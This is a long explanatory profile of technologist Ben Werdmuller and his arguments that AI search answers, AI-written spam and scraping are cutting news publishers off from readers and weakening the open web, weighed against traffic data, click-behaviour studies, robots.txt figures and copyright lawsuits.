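# Ben Werdmuller on AI, search and the future of the open web

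## Who Ben Werdmuller is and what he means by the open web

Ben Werdmuller is a technologist who builds software for publishers and online communities and writes about technology, media and democracy at his site, werd.io. Between 2022 and 2026 he led technology at two American non-profit newsrooms, The 19th and ProPublica. He is now a journalism fellow at Stanford University. He argues that chatbots and AI-written search results are coming between newsrooms and their readers, and that newsrooms should respond by owning their websites and building on technology that no single company controls.

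Werdmuller wants to protect the open web, the part of the internet that anyone can publish to and read without a platform's permission, using public standards. A cook who puts her recipes on a site at her own address is publishing on the open web. Any browser can show the page, any other site can link to it, and if her hosting company drops her, she can move the site elsewhere and keep the address. If she posts the recipes only in a private Facebook group, Facebook decides who sees them. A service can run in a browser without being part of the open web. In a link post titled *Of the web*, Werdmuller highlighted a line saying that people now call anything they can view in a browser "the web", but that this "does not mean it is *of* the web".

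### From Elgg to Stanford

Werdmuller began in 1995 by building websites for local news, according to *About Ben Werdmuller*. His first large project, in 2004, was Elgg, a social network whose code anyone could run and change for free. A university or charity could install it on its own server and set its own rules. Elgg began in higher education. In *Why the open social web matters now*, his opening talk at the FediForum conference in October 2025, Werdmuller recalled that Greenpeace and Oxfam later used it to train aid workers and that Spain's anti-austerity movement organised on it. Facebook also began in 2004, and on the podcast Revolution.Social he called the two "very similar" in their origins because both used the programming language PHP and borrowed from the blogging service LiveJournal.

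From the beginning he wanted separate Elgg sites to connect, so that a student at one university could follow a student at another. That takes an open protocol, a public set of rules for communication that no single company controls. Email uses open protocols, which is why a Gmail user can write to someone whose employer runs its own mail server. Social networks had no equivalent that Elgg could simply adopt, and the standard Werdmuller's team cobbled together did not work out as they had hoped.

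When Werdmuller writes about "the open social web", he usually means the services built on two protocols, ActivityPub and the AT Protocol. ActivityPub links the fediverse, a collection of independently run social services that exchange posts. Someone with an account on a university's Mastodon server can follow and answer someone on a chess club's server, much as the two could email each other. Bluesky uses the AT Protocol.

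His second platform, Known, served the indieweb, a movement of people who publish on sites they own and connect those sites through shared standards. A photographer might post a picture on her own site and see a friend's reply, written on the friend's site, appear underneath it. Known attracted few people beyond those who already believed in the idea, and Werdmuller now tells people building social software about this failure. The publishing company Medium bought Known, and he started work there as an engineer in March 2016, according to *Ben Werdmuller*, his profile on the professional networking site Sifa ID.

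Werdmuller spent 2017 and part of 2018 at Matter, an accelerator for young media companies whose backers included The New York Times and the Associated Press. He ran its West Coast investments, funded 24 companies and mentored a portfolio of more than 70. After that, he spent a year at Unlock, which was building an open protocol for paid memberships on the web, and some time running engineering at a retirement-savings company.

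Werdmuller moved into newsrooms in March 2022, when he became the first chief technology officer of The 19th, which covers gender, politics and policy. In 2023 he began consulting for ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, and from February 2024 to July 2026 he was its senior director of technology, responsible for both engineering and IT (ProPublica, *Ben Werdmuller*). His teams there and at The 19th built encrypted forms for anonymous tips and moved a site holding 17 years of journalism to new software. He is not a journalist and is careful to tell audiences so. He told the non-profit New_ Public that he went into news because he wanted to build technology that could make the world "more informed and equal", and because journalism looked like a counterweight to an industry that was concentrating power (Werdmuller and Kramer, 2026, *Why incredible code isn’t enough*).

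JSK Fellowships' *John S. Knight Journalism Fellowships names 60th class* lists Werdmuller as one of 13 people in the current class, which is at Stanford from September 2026 until May 2027. In *My next experiment*, Werdmuller (2026) gives the thesis he took there, which is that community, and open protocols and platforms for communities, can help build "trust, loyalty, and resilience in news". He sits on the boards of A New Social, which makes tools for connecting people across different open networks, and Tiny News Collective, which supports small local newsrooms. He has also belonged for twenty years to the open protocols movement that he recommends to publishers.

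### What he publishes at werd.io

Posts on the site go back to at least 2006. On its home page, Werdmuller promises work that is "independently published, reader-supported, and free to read". His subjects include AI, news, surveillance and management advice, and he occasionally publishes fiction.

Werdmuller writes both essays and short comments on other people's articles, and anyone quoting him needs to know which they are quoting. The essays set out an argument at length. *Why micropayments can't save news*, from May 2026, runs to 2,150 words and answers a proposal by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that AI agents should pay publishers a few cents per article. The comments are far more common. Each has a link to the article at the top, a quoted passage and a few paragraphs of reaction. On Longform's *Ben Werdmuller*, a reading service's feed of his posts, the comments from mid-May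 to early June 2026 run from 265 to 537 words, including quotations. Most Fridays he gathers several of them into a newsletter, Werdmuller's *Notable links* (2026).

Much of Werdmuller's writing about AI consists of short posts that stay close to other people's opinions. *News will be intermediated by AI. What's next?* (Werdmuller, 2026), a one-minute read from October, discusses a report by Gina Chua and Adiel Kaplan of the Tow-Knight Center for Journalism Futures, which divides the AI-era information business into layers. Newsrooms are mostly in the layer that creates information, where, he observes, they have the least leverage. He endorses the report, discloses that he took part in the discussions behind it, and adds a call for strong portability standards, meaning rules that let people take their data from one service to another. Some older posts contain even less of his own opinion.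 *ChatGPT is not ‘artificial intelligence.’ It’s theft* (Werdmuller, 2023) reproduces a quotation from *America* magazine and a link, without comment. He evidently thought the piece worth reading, but the accusation of theft in the headline came from the magazine.

### The bargain between search engines and publishers

Werdmuller's worry about AI starts from an older arrangement between search engines and publishers. A search engine uses a program called a crawler to copy web pages into an index, which it searches to answer each query with a list of links and a line or two of text for each. Publishers tolerated the copying because the links brought them readers. Visits that reach a site through a link on another service are called referral traffic. When someone searches for how to prune roses and clicks on a gardening magazine's article, for example, the magazine can show them an advertisement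 or try to sell them a subscription. Few publishers ever signed a formal agreement to this arrangement. A site could ask crawlers to stay away, but then it dropped out of the search results.

Google had a financial reason to help publishers succeed. In *21st century democracy requires an open web*, Werdmuller (2020) quoted Richard Gingras, Google's vice-president for news, as saying that the company's income from advertising tools was "entirely dependent on the success of publishers".

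The weak point was always that the search engine decides how much to show on its own page. If someone asks how many grams are in an ounce and Google shows the number above the links, they have no reason to click. A search that ends without a visit to any website is called a zero-click search, and Google was producing them well before generative AI. AI answers do the same for harder questions. A search engine or chatbot generates them in reply to a query, often from publishers' pages. If someone asks whether a sprouted potato is safe to eat, Google's AI Overviews may show a paragraph assembled from several food sites, with the sites listed further down. Werdmuller tried an early version in Arc Search, a mobile app that built a web page containing the requested information instead of a list of results. He titled his post about it *Stripping the web of its humanity*.

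In the FediForum talk, Werdmuller described both answer boxes and AI summaries as business decisions that reduce clicks to news sites. He said fewer clicks lead to fewer page views, subscribers and donors.

He had been uneasy about search for a long time by then, though the earliest evidence is thin. On 2 March 2006 he posted a link to a *Wall Street Journal* article under the heading *How specific content for search engines may be destroying the web*. The passage he quoted compares search engines to a television crew among rowdy fans after a game, who all jostle to get in front of the camera. The idea is that people who want to be found start writing for search engines. Werdmuller added no comment, so the post shows little more than that the subject had caught his attention.

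The 2020 essay contains most of the reasoning he later applied to AI. It begins with feeds, the lists of new posts that websites publish in a standard format such as RSS. Readers could subscribe to any site's feed in any feed-reading app, and publishers kept control of how they produced their work, distributed it, earned money from it and found new readers. By 2020, he argued, publishers controlled only production. Google and Facebook had taken over the rest and kept most of the value. He thought Google's closure of Google Reader contributed heavily to this change, because other feed apps relied on its infrastructure and the whole field became harder to work in without it.

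To explain why this was dangerous, he borrowed the term "supplier power" from the business scholar Michael Porter. It means the leverage that a provider of an essential input has over the businesses that depend on it. In Werdmuller's account, the scarce input was access to readers, which Google and Facebook supplied to newspapers. His example of the harm was the "pivot to video", when publishers reorganised around online video because of viewing figures that turned out to be wrong in Facebook's favour.

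Werdmuller exaggerated when he wrote that without the two companies the "entire news industry" would lose its distribution, revenues and communities. Even then, newspapers with paying subscribers and email lists had other ways to reach people. His analysis of dependence is sounder, and neither it nor his remedies depended on AI. He proposed a non-profit to represent publishers where technical standards are made, grants for open technology, and competition law that could recognise a monopoly even when its product is free, among other remedies.

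### What he thinks of AI

In *The Lenfest AI Collaborative has additional funding*, Werdmuller (2026) describes himself as "very far from being an AI fanboy" but defends a newsroom AI programme that has OpenAI among its funders. ProPublica took part while he was there, and he hired two AI fellows through it. He reports that nobody pressed the newsroom to use a particular vendor or to do anything that would compromise its safety, and that he has no regrets. He thinks the biggest benefit was that newsrooms got back into the habit of sharing code with each other, and that this probably matters more than any of the technology.

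He explains how he reconciles these things in *Good vibes, bad vendors* (Werdmuller, 2026), a long February essay on using AI to write software. He judges AI through "two main lenses": the technology and the companies that sell it. He had changed his mind about the technology. Six months earlier, he wrote, the models produced unreliable code that engineers had to babysit, but now "It works", and people who object to AI need other grounds.

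He has other objections of his own. The coding tools are proprietary, and he estimates, from his own experiments and what friends tell him, that an engineer who relies on one daily will spend hundreds of dollars a week. For decades, free tools had been shifting power to individual programmers, and he sees AI shifting it back to a few large companies. He also writes that Claude Code, the Anthropic tool he praises throughout, "was trained using stolen work".

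His advice to small organisations follows from both views. He thinks they should neither ban the tools nor make staff use them. A named engineer should own every piece of generated code, and a second should review it. Organisations should also watch for lock-in, which he thinks is avoidable so far because source code is plain text that any tool can read, "a kind of open protocol" in his phrase. He called that month's models a "sea change" but also cited research suggesting that language models were "already past the peak". That suggestion has aged badly, because the models went on improving all year.

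The Revolution.Social episode from the following month covered similar ground. The producers' notes list its topics, including how journalists approach AI and how people who build software with it might choose to serve a community. One chapter is titled "AI Can't Do Journalism", though that is the producers' wording. Werdmuller often criticizes employers. In *The honest truth about leaders who want to replace their workers with AI*, published in June, he agreed with the technology writer Mike Masnick that language models help willing employees get more done and give companies no reason to need fewer employees.

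He is also impatient with larger claims about what AI will do. In *AI will be able to defeat you, personally, very soon*, Werdmuller (2026) responded in November to a prediction by Tao Lin, a safety researcher at Anthropic, that nearly everyone on Earth would become unemployable. Werdmuller replied that "AI is not better than you", that it would be transformative in the way spreadsheets were, and that talk of it ending civilisation makes it seem more powerful than it is. This only partly answers Lin, who was talking about capability, while Werdmuller objects to measuring people by their productivity at all. They are closer on jobs than the tone suggests, since Werdmuller accepts that AI will remove some and that it need only be "good enough, and cheap enough" for someone to profit by the replacement. He cites the newspaper chain McClatchy's treatment of its newsrooms as an example, and calls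 the choice "an entirely human decision".

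## How AI answers cut publishers off from their readers

Werdmuller made his fullest case that AI answers threaten newsrooms in his 2024 essay *Dispatches from the media apocalypse*. He describes an online newsroom as a funnel. The newsroom publishes a story, some people find it, and a few of them pay for the work or see advertisements beside it. That money funds more journalism, so the newsroom depends on people finding its stories.

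An AI answer gives readers a publisher's findings without sending them to its site. Suppose a local paper spends a month finding out which schools in its city have lead in their water. A parent who searched for this used to see the headline, click on it, and perhaps sign up for the paper's newsletter. If Google puts the names of the schools at the top of its own page, the parent has what they need and doesn't click. The paper has paid for the reporting but has no chance to show an advertisement or ask for an email address. Werdmuller expected the links to stay on the page but get far fewer clicks. He thought chatbots would do similar damage, since ChatGPT could pass on the findings of an expensive investigation "while never revealing its source".

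Werdmuller blamed social media at least as much as AI answers. People were leaving X, Facebook was sending half as many visitors to news sites as a year earlier, and Instagram made it hard to post links. The Washington Post, one of his opening examples, had lost half its audience since 2020, which means much of that decline came before Google's AI Overviews.

Werdmuller thought newsrooms funded by donations were in a "much rosier" position. Advertisers pay for page visits, and readers who never reach a site are unlikely to subscribe. Donors to The 19th or ProPublica pay for the journalism to have an effect, wherever people encounter it. Alexandra Smith of The 19th had devised a measure called Total Journalism Reach, which adds up website views, republished stories, newsletters, events, podcasts, videos and Instagram posts to show donors the newsroom's full reach.

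This works for Instagram, which reports how many people viewed a post, but a newsroom has nothing to count when an AI answer doesn't name it as the source. Werdmuller acknowledged in his FediForum talk a year later that donors also have to discover a newsroom before they can support it.

### A worked illustration

An imaginary site gets 100,000 visits a month, half of them from search. One visitor in 100 joins the newsletter, and one newsletter subscriber in 20 later pays, so the site gains 1,000 newsletter subscribers and 50 paying readers a month. If search visits fall by 60%, from 50,000 to 20,000, the site gets 70,000 visits, 700 new subscribers and 35 new paying readers. It gains 30% fewer paying readers even though its other readers are as loyal as before.

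The loss is smaller if search visitors are less likely than others to join the newsletter. Suppose 1 in 200 search visitors joins, compared with 3 in 200 other visitors. The site still starts with 50 new paying readers, but the same fall in search leaves it with 42 or 43. If the two rates are swapped, it ends up with 27 or 28. VandeHei (2026), in *Publishers are losing Google traffic as AI answers replace links*, argues that search visitors are worth more than casual visitors from X or Facebook because they arrive wanting something specific. He doesn't compare them with people who come directly to a site they already know, who may well be the most likely to pay.

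### Why publishers can't simply walk away

Werdmuller again uses supplier power, an idea he borrowed from Michael Porter in 2020, to explain why publishers are in a weak position. He thought Google was the only search engine with this kind of power, and that the company had bought it by spending over $21 billion a year to be the default in web browsers.

Werdmuller's other main example was Apple News, where newsrooms often get several times as many reads as on their own sites. But Apple's editors choose which stories to highlight, advertisements have to run through Apple's network, and Apple could close the service at any time. He also pointed to Instagram, which began filtering out political content by default in April 2024, hiding the work of many newsrooms. A publisher that leaves any of these services loses the readers it had there. Email doesn't have this problem, but he admitted that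 newsletter sign-up pages need visitors too, and those visitors come from the same shrinking sources.

Google's AI Overviews are a clear case of what Porter called supplier power. In 2025, the Independent Publishers Alliance complained to the European Commission that most publishers could not keep their articles out of the summaries without disappearing from Google's search results, according to the Columbia Journalism Review's *Traffic Apocalypse* (2025). But Porter's term covers only part of the problem, because Google now also competes with publishers for the attention of the readers it sends them, using answers built partly from the publishers' work.

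### From a shared headline to Google Zero

Werdmuller's view hardened over three years. In May 2023, when Google announced it would put AI-generated answers into search, he shared an article headlined *Google Unveils Plan to Demolish the Journalism Industry Using AI*. He quoted, without comment, its question about how publishers would earn money if users never reached the original work.

A year later, as Google made AI Overviews standard for American users, Werdmuller wrote that the change had "the potential to be a disaster for the web". He urged publishers to form direct relationships with people and to think of them as a community instead of an audience. He acknowledged that things might go in a direction nobody had predicted. Later in 2024, in *Dispatches*, he was much more certain: "Without serious intervention, newsrooms are going to disappear."

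Asked in October 2026 about threats to local journalism, Werdmuller told his and Kramer's readers that "we all know what's happening" with Google Zero and social media referrals. CJR reports that Nilay Patel, of the technology site The Verge, coined "Google Zero" for the "moment when Google Search simply stops sending traffic" to other websites. Werdmuller then said that AI was adding "a new level of intermediation" that could squeeze local newsrooms out again. Search engines have always stood between publishers and readers, but they used to send readers on to the publisher's site. Any company's AI assistant can read the article for them.

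In the same interview, he named a second threat, which weakens his earlier confidence in donations. Non-profit media funders were talking about merging newsrooms and choosing which ones to back, and he feared they would overlook small local ones.

### How far search traffic has fallen

The best evidence on small publishers comes from Chartbeat, which sells traffic-measuring software to thousands of sites. Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines*, from March 2026, cites Chartbeat data showing that search referrals fell over the previous two years by 60% at small publishers, 47% at medium-sized ones and 22% at large ones. Chartbeat counts a publisher as small if it gets 1,000 to 10,000 page views a day, roughly the size of the imaginary site above, and as large if it gets more than 100,000. Its customers aren't a random sample of the web, but the pattern fits Werdmuller's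 worry about local newsrooms, which rarely have a famous name that people will type into a browser.

Google Search referrals to hundreds of publishers fell by 40% between July 2025 and July 2026, twice the previous year's rate, according to Chartbeat figures reported in *Publishers test AI search strategies as Google referrals fall 40%* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). Ziff Davis, which owns PCMag and IGN, said Google referrals to its own sites fell by about 37%, according to *Ziff Davis Says Organic Google Referrals Fell About 37%* (Southern, 2026).

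Some other widely quoted figures make the decline look worse than it is because they start from November 2024, the month of the US presidential election, when Americans were reading a lot of news. One comes from a report by the Reuters Institute, the University of Oxford's centre for the study of journalism, which the university summarises in *News publishers expect search traffic to fall by more than 40%*. The report's Chartbeat data for more than 2,500 news sites show Google Search traffic falling by 33% in the year to November 2025. Tobitt (2026), in *Global publisher Google traffic dropped by a third in 2025*, points out that the fall was only 21% when measured from May 2023. If both figures cover the same sites, search traffic in November 2024 was about 18% higher than 18 months earlier.

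*Link economy breaks as AI reshapes web traffic* (Flynn and Fischer, 2026) uses Similarweb's estimates, which draw on panels of web users and other data, to show visits to top American news sites falling 30%, from about 68 million in November 2024 to 47.6 million in August 2026. This series has the same weakness, since it runs from an election peak to a summer month and includes every kind of visit. Chartbeat's 40% drop is from one July to the next, so the election can't explain it.

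Total page views held up much better than search traffic. Across Chartbeat's publishers, they fell by 6% between 2024 and 2025, which Axios considers normal for a year after an election. Publishers partly made up for lost search visits with direct visits and with clicks from one page of their own site to another. This is good for advertising revenue in the short run but less reassuring for the funnel, because a regular reader who opens a second article adds a page view without adding a new reader. Chatbots haven't replaced the lost search visits. Visits from ChatGPT more than tripled during 2025, but all chatbots together still supplied less than 1% of referrals.

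Google still sends readers to publishers. Search provided 12% of page views for North American publishers in the third quarter of 2026, according to Southern (2026), in *Search Share Fell To 12% For North American Publishers*. A search consultant interviewed for BuzzStream's *Google Zero* says many publishers now believe this traffic will vanish entirely, but that the data don't support this. Buttle (2026), in *Google may buy publishers time*, also expects Google to remain an important source of visitors for years. Werdmuller's argument doesn't depend on traffic falling to zero, because a small newsroom can fail long before it loses all its visitors from Google.

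### What people do when an AI answer appears

Traffic totals can't show why people stopped coming, so researchers have also looked at individual searches. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) uses browsing data from March 2025 that 900 American adults agreed to share. Researchers repeated the searches in April to see which produced an AI summary. On pages with a summary, people clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits and on a source cited in the summary in only 1%. On pages without a summary, they clicked on an ordinary result in 15% of visits.

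Searches that produce AI summaries may differ from those that don't in ways that affect clicks. Google produced summaries for 60% of queries that began with a word like "who" or "why", and someone who wants a quick fact may not have clicked on anything anyway. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the Pew data and found that the gap in clicks remained after they adjusted for the length and form of each query and for each person's habits. They make no claim about cause, because they only observed people and didn't control what those people saw.

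Mail Online reported a larger effect on its own pages. Carly Steven, who runs its search strategy, worked with a software company to examine 5,000 search terms the site targets, according to Tobitt's *Google AI Overviews leads to dramatic reduction in clickthroughs for Mail Online*. When the Mail ranked first and no AI Overview appeared, about 13% of desktop searchers and 20% of mobile searchers clicked through. With an AI Overview, under 5% on desktop and 7% on mobile did. Even when the Mail was the top link inside the summary, its desktop clickthrough rate was 43.9% lower. Steven said she couldn't work out the effect on total traffic because Google wouldn't provide the data.

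The Mail's owner reported an even steeper fall to Britain's competition regulator, from 25.2% to 2.8% on desktop, according to Campaign Asia's *‘The weather is changing’*. The company was asking the regulator to act against Google at the time, so it had good reason to present its worst numbers.

The strongest evidence is an experiment by Agarwal and Sen (2026), described in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*. They had 1,065 Americans who used Google on desktop Chrome install a browser extension for two weeks. Participants were randomly split into three groups. The extension left Google unchanged for one, silently removed AI Overviews for another, and made the third use AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style search. On searches that triggered an AI Overview, people who saw it made 0.38 clicks on ordinary results per search, compared with 0.61 when the extension hid it. That is a reduction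 of 38%, which the researchers later revised to 39.8%. On searches that didn't trigger an AI Overview, these two groups behaved alike, as expected if the summaries caused the drop.

Participants who no longer saw AI Overviews were just as satisfied with their searches as everyone else. Desktop users recruited through a survey site may not behave like people on phones, but random assignment addresses the main weakness of Pew's comparison. The experiment shows that AI answers do reduce visits to websites, as Werdmuller said they would.

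### How much of the fall AI caused

Searches without clicks were becoming more common long before AI Overviews. SparkToro's *In 2026, Less than One Third of Google Searches* (2026) puts their share of American searches at 49% in 2019, 60% in 2024 and 68% in the first four months of 2026. The share has risen faster since 2024, but each figure comes from a different panel of users. SparkToro, which sells audience research software, calls the comparison "a bit of apples and oranges". The 68% also includes searches that were followed by another search. Only 39% of searches ended with no further action, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Search Traffic To Open Web Drops To 23%, Data Shows*.

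In 2024, Werdmuller put the share of Google searches that sent nobody to an outside website at over 65%, while SparkToro put it at 60% for that year. Different panels and definitions could account for the gap. SparkToro's figures show the share rising by about 7.5 percentage points in two years. Starting from Werdmuller's higher figure would make the increase much smaller, which weakens the case against AI.

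Publishers had other problems at the same time. Library Learning Space (2026) reports that referrals from all outside sources fell by 24% between May 2023 and late 2025, slightly more than referrals from Google Search, so referrals from social media and other sites must have fallen at least as much. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) reports that direct visits to news sites also fell after May 2024. Readers who type in a newspaper's address don't see an AI Overview, so some people were probably reading less news. Google also changed its ranking system in August 2024. TechCentral.ie's *AI search results have publishers on the back foot to maintain audiences* (2026), an account of the Reuters Institute's findings, says that nobody knows exactly how much of the decline is due to AI answers.

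In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, AI Overviews appeared on about 42% of searches and cut clicks on those searches by about 38%. If those searches would otherwise have produced as many clicks each as the rest, the summaries were removing roughly 16% of all clicks on ordinary results. That is a serious loss, but much smaller than the 40% that Chartbeat recorded in a single year, even though AI Overviews already existed when that year began. Part of the difference may be that publishers depend unusually heavily on the searches that AI answers best. Some may also come from people who ask a chatbot and never open Google, which UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* identifies as a separate cause of lost web searches.

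The effect also varies between sites. In *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026) compared about half a million English Wikipedia articles with their German and French versions, whose readers mostly didn't yet have AI Overviews. Between May and December 2024, search traffic to the English articles fell by only about 5% relative to the others. This probably understates the effect on readers who were shown summaries, because only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States and Google showed them for only some searches.

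Google disputes that there has been a large overall fall in clicks to websites. In *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks*, Reid (2025), the company's head of search, wrote that total clicks were "relatively stable" from year to year. She said people were searching more, and that their clicks were of higher quality because fewer were followed by a quick return to Google. She dismissed contrary reports as flawed but published no figures. By 2026 she was arguing that AI mostly removes "bounce" clicks, where someone visits a page for a fact and leaves, according to Search Engine Land's *Google’s Liz Reid on AI search changes, query shifts, and AI slop*.

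Reid and SparkToro could both be right, because clicks per search can fall while the number of searches rises. But the experiment gives Google little support. People who saw AI Overviews didn't search more than people who didn't, although two weeks may be too short for habits to change. In a later article about the same experiment, Agarwal and Sen add that visitors who clicked through stayed no longer than visitors in the other group. If AI Overviews had mainly removed worthless visits, the remaining visits should have been longer on average.

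Reid also wrote that people's habits were shifting traffic from some sites to others, especially forums, videos and podcasts. Newsrooms could therefore be losing much of their traffic even if the total is stable.

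## How AI spam and scraping damage the open web

Publishers can lose search visits to spam sites as well as to AI answers. In early 2024, Werdmuller described a "simple and awful" method in which a spammer uses software to rewrite a human reporter's article and publishes the copy, hoping that Google will send searchers there instead of to the original. When this works, the spammer earns money from advertisements on the copy.

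The method is profitable because the text costs almost nothing to produce. If each rewritten article costs one cent to make and earns five cents from advertising, a spammer who publishes 100,000 of them makes $4,000. A newsroom could not survive on four cents an article, and the people who did the original reporting get none of the spammer's money.

Werdmuller feared that work published for free would become raw material for spammers, which "could be the death of the open web". He also complained that Google seemed unwilling to rank machine-written pages lower. He was responding to one publisher's explanation of why it wanted its readers' email addresses, and he gave no figures for how many clicks the spammers' copies were taking.

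### Websites written for chatbots

By November 2026, Werdmuller was also worried about easily generated text that voters might never see. *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (Werdmuller, 2026) discusses the Ballot Brief, a website of AI-written profiles of American election candidates. One man, Ben Torres Ezrick, runs the site, which he built for chatbots as well as voters.

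Werdmuller's post responds to a Washington Post investigation, *How an obscure website became a force in America's election information machine* (Duncan and Schaul, 2026). The reporters worked with a data firm to test chatbots from six companies, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic. They took an address in each of the country's 3,100 counties and asked for a voter's guide to every race there. ChatGPT cited the website, the Ballot Brief, in 22% of its answers, and Microsoft's Copilot cited it in 75%. The site had many mistakes, including crediting a senator with supporting a bill that passed before he took office. Copilot repeated that error to the reporters.

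A chatbot that searches the web may find hardly any pages about a contest between little-known local candidates, so one site that covers every race can end up in a great many answers. Spam sites need clicks, but a site like this can affect voters who have never heard of it. The founder of a similar site, Smarter.Vote, told Duncan and Schaul that AI bots had cited it 1.7 million times, far more than its number of human visitors.

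Werdmuller's headline goes further than the investigation. He doesn't mention that in a second round of tests, ChatGPT cited the Ballot Brief in only 4% of answers. By then the reporters had shown OpenAI their results. Around the same time, Ballotpedia, a long-established site with a team of about 90, fixed a faulty security setting that had been blocking ChatGPT, so either could explain the drop. Claude, however, began linking to the Ballot Brief frequently. Werdmuller's evidence for "right-wing" is that Ezrick was recently an executive at the video platform Rumble. Duncan and Schaul report factual errors but no partisan slant.

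Werdmuller also writes that 42% of American adults use AI to ask questions. But McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, gives 42% as the share of chatbot users who search for information this way. Only about half of adults use chatbots, so the share of all adults would be roughly one in five.

Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) provides better evidence of partisan influence. It describes how NewsGuard, which rates news sites, audited 168 election answers from seven chatbots. Nearly half cited at least one partisan site made to look like local news, and only one answer identified such a site as partisan. NewsGuard sells reliability labels, so it has a commercial interest in the problem.

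Even so, chatbots don't necessarily leave people worse informed overall. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, compared people who researched political issues with a chatbot to people who used ordinary web search. Both groups ended up believing more true things and fewer false ones, to the same extent. But the study covered only four issues during one election, and those issues were probably much better documented than a race for county commissioner.

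Werdmuller said he wasn't sure whether newsrooms should publish their own open, checked information for chatbots to use, or whether interests with more money would outcompete them anyway.

### How publishers' defences shrink the commons

Ballotpedia blocked ChatGPT by accident, but many newsrooms block AI companies deliberately, partly because they have lost visits from search. Anchor Change's *Voters are using AI to fact check* argues that chatbots then draw on whichever sites remain open, which helps anyone who can flood the web with text written for chatbots.

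Three days after his Ballot Brief post, Werdmuller (2026) took up the wider problem in *To protect the web, we need to renegotiate its value*, where he recommended an article from Public Knowledge and Creative Commons, two organisations that campaign for open access to information. In that article, *Creating a New Internet Bargain to Preserve Fair Use*, Macpherson and Tumadóttir (2026) describe publishers using blocks, paywalls or contracts to close off material that used to be open, to stop AI companies taking it. They call this "defensive enclosure", after the fencing-off of common land.

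The process is self-reinforcing. An AI company copies articles that anyone could read and builds a product that competes with them, so the publisher puts up a paywall or blocks automated visitors. Paywalls shut out readers who can't pay, and researchers and archivists may lose access too. AI developers then have less high-quality writing to train their next models on. Werdmuller calls this enclosure "completely rational" for each newsroom, even though it harms everyone when they all do it. He also worries that the companies selling the blocking tools could become monopolies themselves.

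Macpherson and Tumadóttir blame AI companies for a different kind of barrier, which they call "extractive enclosure". These companies sign exclusive contracts for data, sue other companies that scrape, and sometimes disguise their crawlers to get past a site's restrictions.

Most large sites are still open to AI crawlers. AnswerIndex's *llms.txt Adoption & AI Crawler Blocking Index* (2026) checked the top 10,000 websites in November and could read the crawler instructions of 6,368. Of these, 17.8% blocked CCBot, the most widely blocked crawler, and only 6.7% blocked the one OpenAI uses for search. Zyte's *Four in 10 sites block AI bots with robots.txt* gives a much higher figure for the top sites, nearly 40%. Such figures depend heavily on definitions. AnswerIndex's figure for OpenAI's training crawler, for example, fell from 25.2% to 16.8% when it stopped counting sites that had refused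 to show it their instructions. These averages may also understate the loss, because Macpherson and Tumadóttir say the most valuable material is the most likely to disappear.

### How often AI companies ignore robots.txt

A site owner puts these crawler instructions in a text file called robots.txt at a standard address. The owner lists crawlers by name and the pages each should leave alone. A newspaper might ask OpenAI's training crawler, GPTBot, to stay away but allow Google's. Martijn Koster, a Dutch software developer, proposed the system in 1994, according to Zyte's *75% of the web uses robots.txt*. The file is only a request, and a crawler that ignores it can still download the pages.

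Werdmuller writes that crawlers ignore robots.txt "at least 30% of the time". The number comes from TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge AI bots. According to Digiday, TollBit found that 30% of AI bots' scrapes in the last quarter of 2025 violated explicit robots.txt instructions. Werdmuller added "at least". The trend still supports his concern, since TollBit (2025) put the share at 3.3% in the last quarter of 2024 and 13.26% in the second quarter of 2025.

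But TollBit's percentage covers only the pages that bots took, so it doesn't measure how often crawlers ignore the file. A crawler that obeys a prohibition doesn't take the page and adds nothing to the count. If bots take 70 pages with permission and 30 without, the result is 30% whether they obeyed the file a thousand other times or never. The true rate of disobedience could be higher or lower than 30%, and some of the increase may have come from more sites adding prohibitions.

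AI companies also disagree about which visits robots.txt covers. OpenAI says the file may not apply when ChatGPT opens a web page to answer someone's question, because a person started the visit. PPC Land reports that Perplexity takes the same view and that Google's tools of this kind generally ignore the file, while Anthropic says all three of its bots respect it. Some of the violations TollBit counts are therefore probably visits that OpenAI considers legitimate. Publishers still lose clicks to the answers these visits produce.

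Werdmuller adds that almost nobody uses the newer standards designed for AI. Macpherson and Tumadóttir include llms.txt among them, and AnswerIndex found that file on 11.29% of the top 10,000 sites. Werdmuller's own site also has one, but llms.txt helps AI tools find their way around a site and doesn't keep them out.

### Newspapers' lawsuits and fair use

Many publishers have gone to court. *News generative AI deals revealed* (Tobitt, 2026) lists a suit against OpenAI and Microsoft by more than 30 American local newspaper companies with 400 titles between them. *Two more news organizations sue OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement* (Chen, 2026) reported in September that The Seattle Times and Newsday had also sued. In *Two more newsrooms are suing OpenAI. It's complicated*, Werdmuller sympathised with the newspapers' anger but had doubts about using copyright to settle the dispute.

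Werdmuller calls AI "a giant transfer of property" from people with relatively little power to some of the most powerful people in the world. He thinks it's fair to say that the powerful are "strip-mining culture to enrich themselves". But he fears that wider copyright would mainly benefit large rights holders such as Disney, and that protecting culture from some billionaires could give new powers to others.

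The American doctrine of fair use allows some copying without permission, such as quoting a novel in a review. According to ARL, an association of research libraries, courts decide each case by weighing four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the original work, the amount copied, and the effect on the work's market.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, agrees with AI companies that training is fair use. Some copyright owners reply that AI damages their market by filling it with competing work. Under this theory, known as market dilution, a romance novelist could have a case against an AI company whose model produces thousands of new romances, even if none copies a line of hers. Werdmuller quotes the EFF's warning that the theory would let publishers veto anything that might compete with work they own, and he accepts that the danger is real.

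Werdmuller considers only some of what AI companies do with other people's writing to be theft. He describes training as statistical analysis and points out that search engines also have to analyse creative work to build their indexes. He calls it plagiarism when a chatbot reproduces an article word for word, or nearly so, and "unambiguous theft" when a company obtains its training material illegally. His example of such theft is the case authors brought against Anthropic, in which the judge accepted training on books as fair use but not the company's library of pirated copies. Anthropic later settled.

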